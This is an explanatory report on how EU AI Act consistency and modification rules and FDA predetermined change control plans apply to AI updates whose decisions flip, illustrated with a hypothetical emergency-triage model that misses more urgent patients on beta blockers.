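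Good records make it easier to turn real failures into test cases. Koch and Wellbrock list what a company should save for each important action:

- the identity and authority the agent was using
- the version of the rule and the resulting decision
- the facts as they stood at that moment
- the exact action, including the amount and the recipient
- any human approval or exception
- a reference to the result, such as an order number
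- a link to the full record of the run

If only the final payment were on file, an investigator could not tell whether the agent ignored the new estimate or never received it. A new test of the agent would address the first failure, but the second would require repairing the log.

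## Legal duties on consistency and change

Companies that run regression tests usually decide for themselves how much change to accept between versions, but the law narrows that choice for medical software and other high-risk systems. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on future changes with it in advance. Neither the Act nor the FDA sets a general limit on how many decisions may flip.

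A hypothetical example shows how the two regimes would work. Hospital emergency departments use software that reads each patient's symptoms and vital signs and advises staff whether the patient is urgent or can wait. The maker retrains the model and compares the old and new versions on 10,000 past cases, 1,000 of them urgent.

| Patients | Urgent cases | Old version catches | New version catches |
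|---|---|---|---|
| Taking beta blockers | 40 | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) |
| All others | 960 | 864 (90%) | 891 (93%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 915 (91.5%) |

The new version relies more on pulse, but beta blockers slow the heart, so a dangerously ill patient who takes them may have a normal pulse. The new version is better on average, but at least 12 urgent patients whom the old version caught would be told to wait.

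### What Article 15 means by consistent

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The maker must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan.

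Providers of systems that keep learning in use have an extra duty to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. If the triage software gives a group of patients low priority, doctors may test them less. Their records then show fewer serious findings, and the software learns to rate the group as low-risk.

Article 15 requires a consistent level of performance, which a system can achieve without giving the same patient the same answer each time. Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of patients in one run and a different 10% in the next. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but 20% of patients have received two different answers. The duty on "inconsistencies" fits this problem better, but "as resilient as possible" sets no measurable limit.

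Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no numerical tolerance. Recital 74, an explanatory note at the front of the law, ties the required level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to the system's purpose and the state of the art (European Commission, *Recital 74*).

### Dates after the Omnibus

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that those laws require a third party to assess. Many medical devices fall under this rule, so the triage software is probably high-risk in both ways.

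In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay is 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law can limit AI Act duties |
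| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates do not depend on the standards being ready. For a system that is high-risk in both ways, the Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure to use (the one in the product law) but not which date applies. A cautious maker would work to the earlier date.

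The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A maker could therefore keep selling an old model whose decisions flip often, but would have to meet all the high-risk duties if it fixed the problem through a major redesign. This may discourage some repairs. However, medical software must still comply with device law, and systems for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030.

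The rules for medical devices may change again. Industry wanted a single route through device law, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses disappointment that medical technology stayed under the high-risk rules. Health Action International, a campaign group, had argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that the device-law route would leave devices labelled high-risk without meaningful obligations. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would still make device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to these devices, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm.

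### Oversight, monitoring and correction

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard an output and stop the system. Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to draft Commission guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

A nurse can overrule the triage software when a patient looks worse than its advice suggests. But the nurse sees only one answer, and can't tell when a second run or last month's version would have given a different one. For every 10,000 patients, the new version misses 12 more urgent patients on beta blockers than the old one. A nurse who sees 30 patients a shift would see one of these additional missed patients about every 28 shifts, too rarely to notice a pattern.

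The maker is better placed to detect the problem, because Article 72 obliges it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If 50 hospitals each use the software for 200 patients a day, the updated version misses about 12 more urgent patients on beta blockers each day, although it misses fewer urgent patients overall. The maker could find this increase within days if the hospitals report which patients turned out to be urgent and what medicines they were taking.

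The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, so that makers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The template in the 2027 guidance will be voluntary. A maker could therefore plan to monitor only average accuracy, but would have to defend that choice if a regulator challenged it.

Under Article 20, a maker that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform those who supply or use it. A rollback would probably be the fastest correction for the triage software, since the old version was safer for patients on beta blockers. However, the duty depends on a breach, and the maker and the regulator may disagree about whether one has occurred because Article 15 sets no numerical threshold.

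### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", defined as a change that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It exempts changes that a system learns in use if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

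The maker of the triage system releases its updates by hand, so the exemption for systems that adapt automatically may not apply. But the definition excludes planned changes. If the original assessment described periodic retraining and how the maker would test each new version, the maker has a good case that it doesn't need a new assessment.

If the update was unplanned, the answer depends on whether it affects compliance. The maker could point out that overall accuracy rose, but a regulator could reply that catching 60% of urgent cases in a recognisable group of patients is not an appropriate level of accuracy. The maker judges this first, and can do so properly only if it has tested that group separately.

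*Modification Threshold Framework*, an unsigned compliance guide, advises companies to set their own numerical triggers. One suggestion is a change of more than 0.03 in AUC, a measure of how well a system separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For software that gives only two answers, AUC is the average of two shares: the urgent patients it catches and the non-urgent patients it correctly lets wait. If the second share is 80% in both versions, the calculation is

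$$\frac{0.90 + 0.80}{2} = 0.850 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.915 + 0.80}{2} = 0.8575$$

The change is 0.0075, a quarter of the trigger, so the update would pass. The guide also recommends a trigger for each subgroup, which would catch the problem if the maker tracked patients on beta blockers.

### Technical standards

European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into tests. When the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard complies with the duties it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, human oversight and quality management with monitoring after sale.

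Few of the standards are ready. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, on quality management, as published, but the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks it as not harmonised, so following it does not yet bring the legal benefit of a harmonised standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still lists the standard most relevant to decision flips, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, as a draft.

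The public descriptions of these standards mention neither a repeat-run test nor a permitted flip rate. The full texts, which standards bodies sell, may include such requirements. In the meantime, appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers makers to existing international documents, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring classifier performance.

If Europe adopts a tolerance for flips, it will probably appear in one of these standards and not in the Act, so it matters who writes the standards and how. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how they are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

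### Change control plans in the United States

In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA submission before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan removes this step for specific changes that the FDA has already reviewed. The agency issued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

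A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). For the triage software, they might look like this:

- The description of changes states that the maker will retrain the model twice a year on new hospital records, with the same inputs and purpose.
- The protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
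- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned retraining and explains how the tests control those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device on all three of its main routes to market. After that, the maker can release each planned change without going back to the agency, as long as it follows the plan and its own quality system.

The tests matter most for flips. According to a summary by The FDA Group, a consultancy, an earlier FDA draft covering all types of device said that the protocol should contain acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and plans for informing and training users and for monitoring the device after release. Because the maker chooses the criteria before it sees the results, it can't loosen them to pass an update that it has already paid to develop.

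The same draft names changes that generally do not belong in a plan. The table applies it to the triage software.

| Change | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes every agreed test | Release under the plan |
| Planned retraining that fails a test | No release under the plan |
| Use for children, if the FDA cleared it only for adults | New submission |
| Change that needs new clinical data | Usually a new submission |
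| Repair of a safety problem found in use | Possibly a new submission |
| Small change that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No submission, but the maker documents it |

A plan should cover only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) observes that the final AI guidance stays close to its draft on which changes are suitable. It isn't always clear which changes belong in a plan. In the draft for all devices, the FDA gave a change involving heart-rhythm alarms for hospital use as an example of one that does not. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* objects that this change seemed unlikely to create a new risk.

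### The triage update under a US plan

If the only acceptance criterion for the triage software is that it must catch at least 90% of urgent cases, the maker can release the new version, which catches 91.5%, without telling the FDA first, and patients on beta blockers are worse off. If the plan also requires at least 85% in each of a list of patient groups, including people on beta blockers, the new version fails and stays off the market.

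The plan therefore protects only the groups it lists, but FDA reviewers see the criteria beforehand and can ask the maker to add another group. In Europe, the organisation that assesses the device could do the same if the maker includes the planned retraining in the original assessment. An unplanned European update that the maker judges minor may get no outside review.

A harmful update could also reach patients faster than its correction. The maker can release the flawed version under the plan, but the draft for all devices does not allow such plans to cover changes that address safety issues, so the maker might need a new submission to release a corrected model. A plan that keeps the old version available and specifies when to return to it would reduce this risk, if the FDA accepted it.

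If the triage software uses a language model, the protocol should also include running each case several times with the settings hospitals will use. The three-part structure allows this test, but the maker or the FDA has to ask for it.

### A voluntary control in finance

Financial companies can also adopt controls that no law requires. FINOS, a foundation through which banks and technology companies develop open-source software, publishes a governance framework with a catalogue of AI risks. One entry, *Instability in foundation model behaviour*, describes how the same prompt can produce different outputs and gives several causes.

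One cause of instability is that a provider may change its model without telling customers. A bank that tested a model for sorting complaints could then be using one it has never tested. Pinning, which means staying on a named version, prevents this where the provider offers it. FINOS warns that random variation can cause instability even in a pinned model. Pinning also would not have prevented the faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025, which changed Claude's answers without a new model version. Small changes to a prompt can also cause instability, and attackers can exploit them to weaken a system's defences.

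According to the entry, a company that relies entirely on the provider's own tests, for instance because the model changes several times a day, is trusting the provider with the outcome. To keep some control, a bank could rerun a fixed set of complaints every night and compare the decisions with those from the day before.

The entry sets no tolerance and is not legally binding, but it can help a bank prepare for the AI Act. Credit scoring is an Annex III use, so a bank that builds its own scoring system will need evidence of consistent performance by December 2027. A year of nightly comparisons would be a good start on that evidence.

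### Fixed limits or tolerances that depend on context

One argument for fixed numbers is that they are easier to enforce. If the law required triage software to catch at least 85% of urgent cases in every major patient group, the update would clearly be unlawful. Under Article 15, a regulator would first have to establish what level was appropriate. Without numbers, compliance can also depend on paperwork rather than results. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the duty into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the maker has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A maker could answer yes even if the results were poor.

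Numbers would also let hospitals compare products. Makers that choose their own metrics will tend to pick ones that make their systems look good, and a buyer can't easily compare one product's average accuracy with another's AUC.

A single legal limit on flip rates for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some or too lax for others, because the harm from a flip varies greatly. A 1% flip rate would hardly matter in software that sorts routine post, but in an emergency department with 200 patients a day, chance could change the advice for two patients daily. The limit would also soon be out of date as models improve.

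If a limit covered only how often the software's advice changes when the same case is run again, a maker could meet it by removing the randomness from the software, even if some patients then got the same wrong advice every time. The limit would also have to specify the number of runs.

Another problem with limits for small groups is that good software can fail them by chance. Suppose the software catches 90% of urgent cases in every group, and the law requires at least 85% in a test with 40 urgent cases per group. Each group then has about a 10% chance of failing. With ten groups, the chance that at least one fails is about 65%, so good software would usually be rejected. With 200 urgent cases per group, the chance that at least one of the ten fails drops to roughly 9%. But in the triage example, finding 200 urgent patients on beta blockers would take about 50,000 past cases, which a small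 company may not have.

The best compromise is probably to standardise the test and let the limit depend on the use. A standard for triage software could specify how many times to run each case, which patient groups to report separately and how many urgent cases each group must include. The maker would declare its results in the instructions for use, as it must already do for accuracy, and every update would have to stay within them. Regulators could add a fixed minimum for uses such as emergency triage, where a single wrong answer can be fatal.
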